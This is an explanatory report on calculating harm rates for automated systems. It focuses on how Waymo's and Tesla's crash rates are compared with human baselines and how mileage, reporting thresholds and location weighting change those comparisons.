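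Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers don't disclose their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues looked at the telecoms company Verizon's data on cyberattacks against large financial firms. Confirmed data breaches made up about 87% of the recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next. Firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves and never report them, which is much more likely than attackers almost always succeeding. When the success rate is implausibly high, most of the attempts are probably missing from the denominator.

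Downloads and web searches, like the GitHub stars in the deepfake study, track popularity instead of use. A scandal about an app can make thousands of curious people download it, so incidents per download might fall in the same week that abuse is spreading. Sudden jumps in these counts that coincide with news stories are a warning sign. Even one month of real usage figures would help an analyst check whether the counts are a roughly accurate proxy for use.

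### When to report total harm or give no rate

Analysts should report total harm beside the rate whenever use is changing quickly, because the two can move in opposite directions. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, IATA's accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but deaths rose to 394, largely because of two major crashes. People planning emergency services or compensation need the total, while someone deciding whether to board a plane needs the rate.

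Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They add that a full account would subtract the crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

The fall in the rate is less certain than it looks. The 2025 mileage is an estimate, scaled up from Waymo's miles using the average of two figures for its share of the industry: 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. A share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage unless every company crashes equally often per mile, and whether they do is one of the things a crash rate should measure. The 2025 rate would be roughly 4.4 using the 49% alone and roughly 7.5 using the 68% alone. Both are below 9.4, but some of the fall probably comes from NHTSA's higher reporting threshold. The rise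 in the total is more certain, because the higher threshold would have reduced the count.

Sometimes it is better to give no rate. Mengesha and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a change should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the figures behind it. If harm per use seems to have risen by 20% but exposure could be off by a factor of two, the analyst can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their software for searching incident databases also gives no trend when either period has fewer than three clear matches.

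They gave no rate for wrongful arrests or for the attacks on financial firms. For the arrests, the available figures were a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. Those searches didn't include any by the state and local police who made the arrests, so dividing the arrests by the searches would have been meaningless.

An analyst without a rate can still publish the count, its sources and who holds the missing exposure figure. The analyst can also say how much exposure would have to change to explain the trend. For example, recorded breaches across the financial sector rose by 40%, from 927 to 1,300. If reporting stayed the same, attempted attacks would also have had to rise by 40% to keep the success rate level. A security expert may be able to judge whether that is plausible. However, reporting probably didn't stay the same, because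 the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year.

When a fleet's mileage is unknown, comparing the crashes it caused with those it was in but didn't cause can sometimes help. Most other systems have no such substitute. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers to decide which exposure data to record before they release a system, because the data may be impossible to recover later. For example, a hospital that doesn't flag AI-assisted decisions this year may never be able to calculate this year's incident rate.

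## Building a human baseline: Waymo's crash record

A robotaxi crash rate is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. Governments count human drivers' crashes and estimate their mileage, but their records differ from robotaxi records in what they count, where the driving took place and which crashes were reported. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so both its own researchers and outsiders have been able to account for these differences. The result is the best-documented comparison between an AI system and people doing the same task.

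### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Waymo's crash rate and the human baseline have to use the same unit. Suppose human drivers in a city cover 100 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two cars. That is 1 crash per million miles. Counting each vehicle in each crash separately gives 200 crash involvements, or 2 per million miles.

Now suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles in the same city, as well as the human drivers do. It will be in about 20 crashes, or 2 per million miles, nearly all of them with human-driven cars. An analyst who divides the city's crashes by its miles gets a human rate of 1 per million miles and concludes that robotaxis are twice as dangerous. The correct human rate is 2, because the robotaxi count includes every crash a robotaxi was in, and the human count has to treat each human-driven car the same way.

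This mistake is common because official statistics often list crashes instead of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo calculates that this is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The average is a little under two vehicles per crash because some crashes involve only one. If a robotaxi fleet were as safe as the average driver, comparing its crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make it look about 78% worse.

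Counting injured people causes a similar problem. If a robotaxi hits a human-driven car, the injuries are divided by the robotaxi's miles alone, but if two robotaxis collide, the injuries are divided by the miles of both. Injuries per mile would fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed just as often. The federal crash reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone, inside or outside its car.

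### Waymo's method

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied the company's method to 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo still uses it for its regular updates. The human baseline takes four steps:

1. Count the passenger vehicles in police crash records for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out crashes on freeways.
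2. Divide by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on the same types of road, using official traffic estimates.
3. For the any-injury rate only, divide by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. Adjust the rate for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from its reports to NHTSA. The company leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police records list parked cars as fixed objects rather than crashed vehicles.

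The fourth step is needed because robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often a busy district. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the counties into cells of about half a square mile and calculated a human crash rate for each. They then averaged the cells' rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage:

human baseline = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

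Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the human rate weighted to match is 5. A robotaxi fleet with the same crash rate as people in each area would also have an overall rate of 5, but compared with the unweighted human rate of 3, it would look 67% worse.

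Chen and colleagues found that weighting raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on the severity of the crash, and by 12% to 20% in Phoenix's county. In Los Angeles the effect ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. Across Waymo's cities combined, weighting raised the human any-injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, or 29%, according to Waymo's (2025) release notes on data through July 2024. This makes Waymo look better, but it corrects a real bias. The company publishes the human crashes, human mileage and Waymo mileage for each cell, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

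Waymo doesn't adjust its human baseline for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Chen and colleagues could test the effect of this adjustment only in San Francisco, where matching Waymo's hours changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says overnight driving makes up about four times as large a share of its miles as it does of the average person's. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so without the adjustment the human baseline is probably slightly too low.

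*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations for comparisons of this kind. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The working group included people from Waymo, its rival Cruise, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the reinsurer Swiss Re and several universities. The first recommendation is to match both the crashes and the exposure on the two sides. The group says that analysts who can't remove a bias should test how much it matters or choose the option that makes the automated cars look worse. It also advises against assuming that a fleet with few minor crashes will have few severe ones.

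Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one robotaxi goes 1 million miles between crashes and its human baseline is 750,000, while another goes 500,000 and its baseline is 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their baselines, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

### Results through June 2026

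As of late November, Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company released them in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

| Threshold | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
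| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes instead of about 180. The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169, so these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

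The any-injury baseline depends on two adjustments that favour Waymo. The table shows the results with each removed in turn. The figures without location weighting are approximate, because calculating them required assuming that weighting still raises the human rate by 29%, as it did in 2024.

| Human any-injury baseline | Rate per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% lower |
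| Without the 32% under-reporting correction | 2.56 | 74% lower |
| Without location weighting | about 2.9 | 77% lower |
| Without either | about 2.0 | 66% lower |

Waymo would still have about a third as many injury crashes per mile as people if both adjustments were wrong. The under-reporting correction is the less certain of the two because it is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and the share of crashes people report may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and its advantage there is also 82%, which is good evidence that the correction doesn't explain its advantage in injury crashes.

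The human rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's crash rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage over human drivers is much larger in San Francisco because the human crash rate there is more than three times Phoenix's. Comparing the San Francisco fleet with Phoenix drivers would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. National averages are an even worse baseline for a service that operates in a few large cities.

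San Francisco also strongly affects the overall result. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. Without San Francisco, Waymo's advantage would be about 73%. If the San Francisco baseline were twice as high as it should be, the overall advantage would be about 76%.

San Francisco's high human crash rate probably reflects more than differences in police reporting. Serious injuries, which police are less likely to miss, are also about four times as frequent there as in Phoenix, while airbag crashes are only about 1.5 times as frequent. More collisions with pedestrians and cyclists would explain both figures, since these often injure someone without setting off an airbag.

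### The IIHS study

Waymo makes the human and robotaxi crash records comparable by adding unreported crashes to the human side. In their July 2026 study for IIHS, Teoh and colleagues instead removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported.

Merging duplicates reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 incidents, and exclusions left 736 crashes. Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. The researchers gave little weight to repair costs or tows, since a light knock to a robotaxi's sensors can lead to expensive repairs and a tow.

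Of the 159 crashes (22%) classed as reportable or possibly reportable, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The human baseline had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
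| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate.

The overall figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing all 372 with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look 83% worse than people. Waymo would look 88% better if the comparison counted only the 25 crashes that the researchers felt sure a person would report. They included the "maybe" cases to avoid making Waymo look safer than it is.

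Jang checked the judgements by giving a language model a written version of the same test. The model classed 26.8% of a similar set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%. Readers who distrust the researchers' judgement therefore have some reason to lower the estimate slightly.

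The pooled human rate may also be a weakness, because Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the baseline from 4.06 to 3.84, which changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had an 81% lower injury crash rate than human drivers, almost the same as the 82% Waymo reported. The IIHS rates were 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's figures were 0.67 and 3.77. Both IIHS rates are about 2.5 times lower because the study left out many of Waymo's minor injuries and didn't adjust the human rate for unreported crashes or location. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods are unlikely to share the same reporting error, although both rely on Waymo's mileage.

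### Two answers for San Francisco

The biggest disagreement is over San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction and IIHS reports 35%. Much of the gap arises because Waymo's figure is for injury crashes, while the IIHS figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS rates are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction, though Waymo's rate is based on just five crashes.

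The 35% is probably too low because California's crash database is missing many minor human crashes. Police agencies there have to submit injury crashes but not others, and Chen and colleagues note that some submit few or no crashes without injuries. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes that IIHS counted in the San Francisco area, compared with 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco's true share matched Austin's, Waymo's advantage would be about 50%. With Phoenix's share it would be about 64%, but Arizona's police also record crashes with less damage than California's are supposed to.

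A jump in the official mileage figures also lowers the human rate. According to those figures, human driving in the San Francisco area rose by 29% from 2023 to 2024, while crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. Most of Waymo's San Francisco miles in the study were driven in 2024, so an error in that year's human mileage matters more. Using the 2023 human rate would give a reduction of 43%. Teoh and colleagues kept the official figures after finding that the problem didn't change their overall conclusions.

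Waymo's injury baseline of 6.71 per million miles is 5.3 times as high as the IIHS baseline of 1.27. The under-reporting correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and location weighting for up to another 1.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 probably comes mostly from the choice of area. IIHS used the whole urbanized region, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, but Waymo's cars mostly stayed within the city of San Francisco during the study.

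Waymo's area better matches the streets where its cars drove. The IIHS baseline is easier to reproduce and has fewer adjustments that could go wrong. A city official who wants a cautious estimate for San Francisco could use the 76% figure for injuries, but the 35% figure is a poor guide because some human crashes are missing.

### Can outsiders trust company data?

Waymo employees developed most of the method, and the company benefits from a good result. Waymo publishes its mileage although no federal rule requires it to, and an inflated figure would lower its crash rate. But the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure to erase Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. Waymo also has to report mileage to California's utilities regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 33.3 million miles for the third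 quarter of 2026. An exaggeration that large would be difficult to hide unless Waymo also misled the regulator.

Hiding injury crashes would be risky too, because NHTSA can investigate and the other people involved may complain. A company can also mislead more subtly by choosing which results to feature. In June 2025, Waymo stopped showing its comparison of police-reported crashes on its main safety page, citing the missing minor crashes in California. The reason is sound and the results could still be downloaded, but Waymo's advantage had been smaller on this measure than on injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, cites an early study of 7.1 million miles that found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80% reduction in injury crashes.

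In October 2024, after comments from readers, Waymo began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It also introduced location weighting in that update, which improved its results far more than the added crashes worsened them.

The IIHS study is the best independent check so far, but it isn't completely independent because it uses Waymo's mileage and the company's own accounts of its crashes. Two of its three authors, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, also helped Waymo employees write the RAVE checklist. They want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, because outsiders can't currently calculate a comparable rate for companies that keep their mileage private. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good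 enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Empty cars

Empty robotaxis lower Waymo's injury count because no one is aboard to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty, close to the 48% in the IIHS study.

Of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, 28% caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. Among crashes with people aboard the robotaxi, the share was 44%. This narrowed the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, and Jang attributes about 42% of the original gap to empty cars. That figure applies to the share of crashes that cause an injury and can't be carried over to Waymo's lower injury rate per mile.

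The IIHS figures give a rough idea of the effect on that rate. An injury or unknown injury severity was recorded in 15 of Waymo's 33 crashes with people aboard and 6 of its 31 crashes with no one aboard. With unknown severities included for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate was 75% below the human one. If the empty cars had carried people and the same share of their crashes had fallen into this group as for occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been about 66% below the human one. These are small numbers, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

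Airbags deploy even in an empty car, so airbag crashes are a cleaner test than injuries. The 82% reduction in these crashes suggests that most of Waymo's advantage comes from fewer or less violent crashes rather than fewer people to hurt.

Waymo's crash rate also depends on whether the denominator includes miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total miles rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%. If half of all its miles were empty, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate per mile driven. Ordinary taxis also drive some miles empty, so a comparison with taxi drivers would probably be more favorable to Waymo.

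For a city, the total number of crashes matters more. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, robotaxis reduce total injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of their miles replace human driving. The rest could be empty driving or trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made by car. This assumes that the extra traffic doesn't cause crashes among other drivers.

### Freeways

None of these results show how safe Waymo is on freeways. The company's human baseline covers only surface streets, and its cars made no driverless freeway trips during the period IIHS studied. Freeways accounted for about 22% of human crash involvements in the areas studied.

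Waymo has since begun using freeways, though it stopped for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human freeway baselines for future comparisons. Waymo will need to keep freeway and city-street mileage separate, because comparing the combined mileage with a human rate for city streets would make its record look better than it is.

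### Insurance claims

Insurers need to know what crashes cost as well as how often they happen. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the US insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently. A crash count covers only frequency. A robotaxi that crashed half as often as a human-driven car could still cost as much to insure if each repair cost twice as much.

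Swiss Re and Waymo have compared liability claims, which other people make when they hold a vehicle's operator responsible for damage or injury. Di Lillo and colleagues grouped claims against human drivers by the policyholder's zip code, then weighted them by where Waymo drove. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than the human baseline, and no injury claims.

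The second covered 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results:

| Human comparison group | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Claims measure something slightly different from crash involvements. A robotaxi hit from behind at a red light counts as a crashed vehicle, but its operator may never face a claim. This could be one reason Waymo does better on claims than on police-reported crashes. The results still don't meet all of NAMIC's demands, because they measure the number of claims and not their cost. They also don't include the cost of repairing Waymo's own cars and sensors.

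### Which human driver?

Comparing Waymo with the average driver is open to criticism because the human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's figures might look less impressive when compared with those for new cars with modern driver assistance.

The claims study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of these newer cars. The newer cars' rate was therefore about 20% below average for injury claims, and it was about 14% below for property damage. If newer cars also had 20% fewer injury crashes, the human baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 3.0, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 78%. Comparing Waymo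 with newer cars clearly reduces its advantage, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

Professional drivers might be the fairest comparison for a taxi service, but there is little public data on them. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in San Francisco, using a human rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. That rate is far higher than the police-based rates because it includes many minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the assumptions behind it, some of which would have exaggerated it and made Cruise look better.

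Waymo also uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road when a conflict begins. It compares its software with this model in simulations, but can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers who are sober and attentive. Police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk or distracted, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace a typical mix of car trips should use the average driver, including drunk drivers, because robotaxis might prevent their crashes too. A careful, sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi instead of driving needs a stricter baseline. Careful drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than average to match Waymo's rate, and there is no way to tell whether they do without knowing how many miles they drive.

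## Checking a rate when only the company knows the mileage: Tesla

Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to recalculate its crash rate. Tesla mostly publishes results, and outsiders long had to guess how far its robotaxis had driven. Outsiders can still test Tesla's rates by comparing definitions, redoing the arithmetic and looking for official records of the same crashes.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes in customers' cars while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. Its crash rate measures the software and a human driver together, so it can't show how safe the car would be without the driver. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD, and some now have no human supervisor on board.

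### What Tesla counts as a collision

In its February 2026 update, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven on FSD in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is 0.19 per million miles. In November 2025, Tesla had reported that the average US driver had one major collision per 699,000 miles, or 1.43 per million. By those figures, FSD's rate is 87% lower.

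*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains that a major collision is one that sets off airbags or other restraints that can't be reset. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts as an FSD crash if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad situation and hits a barrier eight seconds later, the federal rule covers the crash but Tesla's FSD count does not. If Tesla then counts it as manual driving, the comparison favours FSD both by leaving the crash out of FSD's count and by adding it to the manual count.

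Tesla updates its figures every quarter but reports the last twelve months together. If the collision rate doubled in the latest quarter and mileage was the same in all four, the published rate would rise by only 25%.

For the US average, Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Vehicles are the right unit to count, but the threshold differs from the one in Tesla's own count. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the baseline includes tow-aways with no airbag deployment, which Tesla's own count leaves out. If half the vehicles in the baseline had no airbag deployment, a matching baseline would be about 0.72 vehicles per million miles, and FSD's advantage would fall from 87% to 74%.

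Tesla acknowledges that its method has limitations, some of which make the US average too low. For example, it doesn't adjust the average for unreported crashes, although Waymo's injury baseline does. The adjustment would probably be smaller for crashes bad enough to need a tow truck.

The baseline for minor collisions is weaker. Tesla takes the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars and applies it to the US average for major collisions. The result, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, therefore partly reflects the collisions of Tesla drivers.

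### The road-mix problem

Drivers mostly used Tesla's older system, Autopilot, on highways, where crashes are less common per mile. Suppose human drivers and automated systems both have 0.2 crashes per million highway miles and 1.0 per million city miles. Suppose also that cars using an automated system drive 60% of their miles on highways, while ordinary drivers drive 30% of theirs there.

system: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52 crashes per million miles

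drivers: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76 crashes per million miles

The system looks 32% safer than the drivers, although it is exactly as safe as they are on every road. Comparing each type of road separately, or weighting both rates by the same mix of roads, corrects this.

A changing mix of roads can also make a system look worse. City and other non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. At the crash rates in the example, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by 10%.

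Tesla has published separate highway and non-highway figures since November 2025. This largely deals with the problem for comparisons with manually driven Teslas, but not for comparisons with the US average. The government data have no matching split, so Tesla estimates one. It calculates the ratios of manually driven Teslas' highway and non-highway rates to their overall rate, then applies those ratios to the US average.

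Suppose manually driven Teslas do half their miles on highways. At the rates above, their overall rate is then 0.6, their highway rate is a third of that, and their city rate is five-thirds of it. If ordinary drivers' overall rate of 0.76 is split in the same proportions, the baselines are 0.25 for highways and 1.27 for cities. Both are 27% too high, so a system no safer than ordinary drivers would look 21% safer on each type of road. Tesla defends applying its own fleet's proportions to other drivers by saying that its fleet of more than three million US cars is reasonably representative, but a fleet that large can still do more highway driving than average.

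Koopman adds that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear. Fatality rates on some state highways can be about five times those on interstates, so a single highway category can also mix roads with very different risks.

Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars on four types of road is more informative. It comes from Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence for exemptions from European vehicle rules. EVwire gives the reductions in major collisions, from roughly 3 billion km of North American driving in 2025:

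| Road type | FSD compared with manually driven Teslas |
|---|---|
| Highways | 44.7% fewer |
| Arterial roads | 68.8% fewer |
| Urban roads | 49.6% fewer |
| Local streets | 40.3% fewer |

These reductions are large but well below 87%. Much of the advantage over the US average must therefore come from the cars, their owners, the roads they use or the mismatched thresholds. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. The remaining weakness of that comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at confusing roadworks, those difficult miles count as manual driving.

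Tesla's European figures need the same check. According to zecar, the company claims 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in five EU countries. Highways accounted for 41.9 million of the 65 million km, or 64%, so the overall ratio is hard to interpret without the highway share for manual driving.

### The older Autopilot figures

Before November 2025, Tesla's reports focused on Autopilot and didn't separate types of road. In the third quarter of 2018, Teslas went 3.35 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.92 million without it, according to InsideEVs, so the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower. By the first quarter of 2025, the figures were 7.44 million and 1.51 million, so the rate with Autopilot was 80% lower.

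Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, reanalysed early Autopilot figures in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data*. Tesla hadn't published the mix of roads or the ages of its drivers, so he estimated both from other sources. Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower in the unadjusted figures, 10% lower after adjusting for road type, and 11% higher after adjusting for age as well. These results are good evidence that the published figures couldn't establish that Autopilot made driving safer, but poor evidence that it made driving more dangerous, because they depend on how well the outside data fit Tesla's customers. We can also learn little from them about FSD today, which is different software on a different mix of roads.

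### What the federal filings add

Tesla has to report serious crashes involving its driver-assistance systems to NHTSA, which gives outsiders a second count. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 such crashes in July 2026, the most in any month, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths and questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records. The July record could reflect more use of the systems rather than a higher crash rate, and outsiders can't tell which without the mileage.

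Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the filings for January to September 2026. Its growth figures imply that this was 171% more than a year earlier. FSD subscriptions rose by only 67% over the year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent report on Tesla's results (苏, 2026), so airbag crashes per subscription rose by about 62%. That is a reason to ask Tesla for its quarterly mileage, but it doesn't show that FSD became more dangerous, because the filings also cover Autopilot and subscribers may be using FSD for more of their driving. For crashes per mile to stay level, mileage would have had to grow to about 2.7 times what it was a year earlier.

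### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. It began removing the monitors in January 2026, but Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. That update showed paid robotaxi miles only in a chart without exact figures. Until May 2026 Tesla also withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes. Its critic Dan O'Dowd, founder of The Dawn Project, said the company was "terrified" of what the public would learn. Without those accounts, outsiders could seldom tell how a crash had happened.

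In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 times per million miles. It compared this with two human baselines. Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles implies 3.5 crashes in 800,000 miles, so by that measure the robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. A figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, implies 1.6 crashes. Fortune described the robotaxis' rate as eight times that human rate, though 14 divided by 1.6 is closer to nine.

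The higher multiple was probably calculated from the national rate of crashes, not the rate of crashed vehicles. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would be in about 2.6 crashes over 800,000 miles, and the robotaxis' crash rate would be about five times as high.

Reporting thresholds matter even more. IIHS found that people would or might have reported only 22% of earlier robotaxi crashes to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would remain, close to the human figure. Tesla's true share could be higher, because most of its crashes came after NHTSA raised its reporting threshold. But the monitors may have prevented some crashes, so the software alone could crash more often than any of these rates suggest.

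The assumed mileage has a smaller effect. If the cars had driven 600,000 miles, the multiple based on Tesla's baseline would be 5.3 instead of 4. At a million miles, it would be 3.2.

### Driverless robotaxis

Tesla now publishes its driverless miles every week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported a total of 1 million by September 3. The total was nearly 2 million by the end of September and about 3.1 million by October 18.

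Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's records through September, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The table shows how the crash rate changes when the crashes and miles don't cover the same driving.

| Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 driverless | 2.0 million, through September | 12 | None |
| 24 driverless | 3.1 million, through October 18 | 8 | Miles run 18 days longer than crashes |
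| 24 driverless | 1.0 million, through September 3 | 24 | Miles stop nearly four weeks early |
| All 43 | 2.0 million driverless | 22 | Miles driven with a monitor are missing |

The first row is the best estimate, though late filings could still raise it. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, under an older rule that covered more minor contacts. Tesla's rate therefore looks worse, but IIHS had screened Waymo's crashes, while the 24 Tesla crashes come from unscreened filings and happened in different cities and on different dates from Waymo's.

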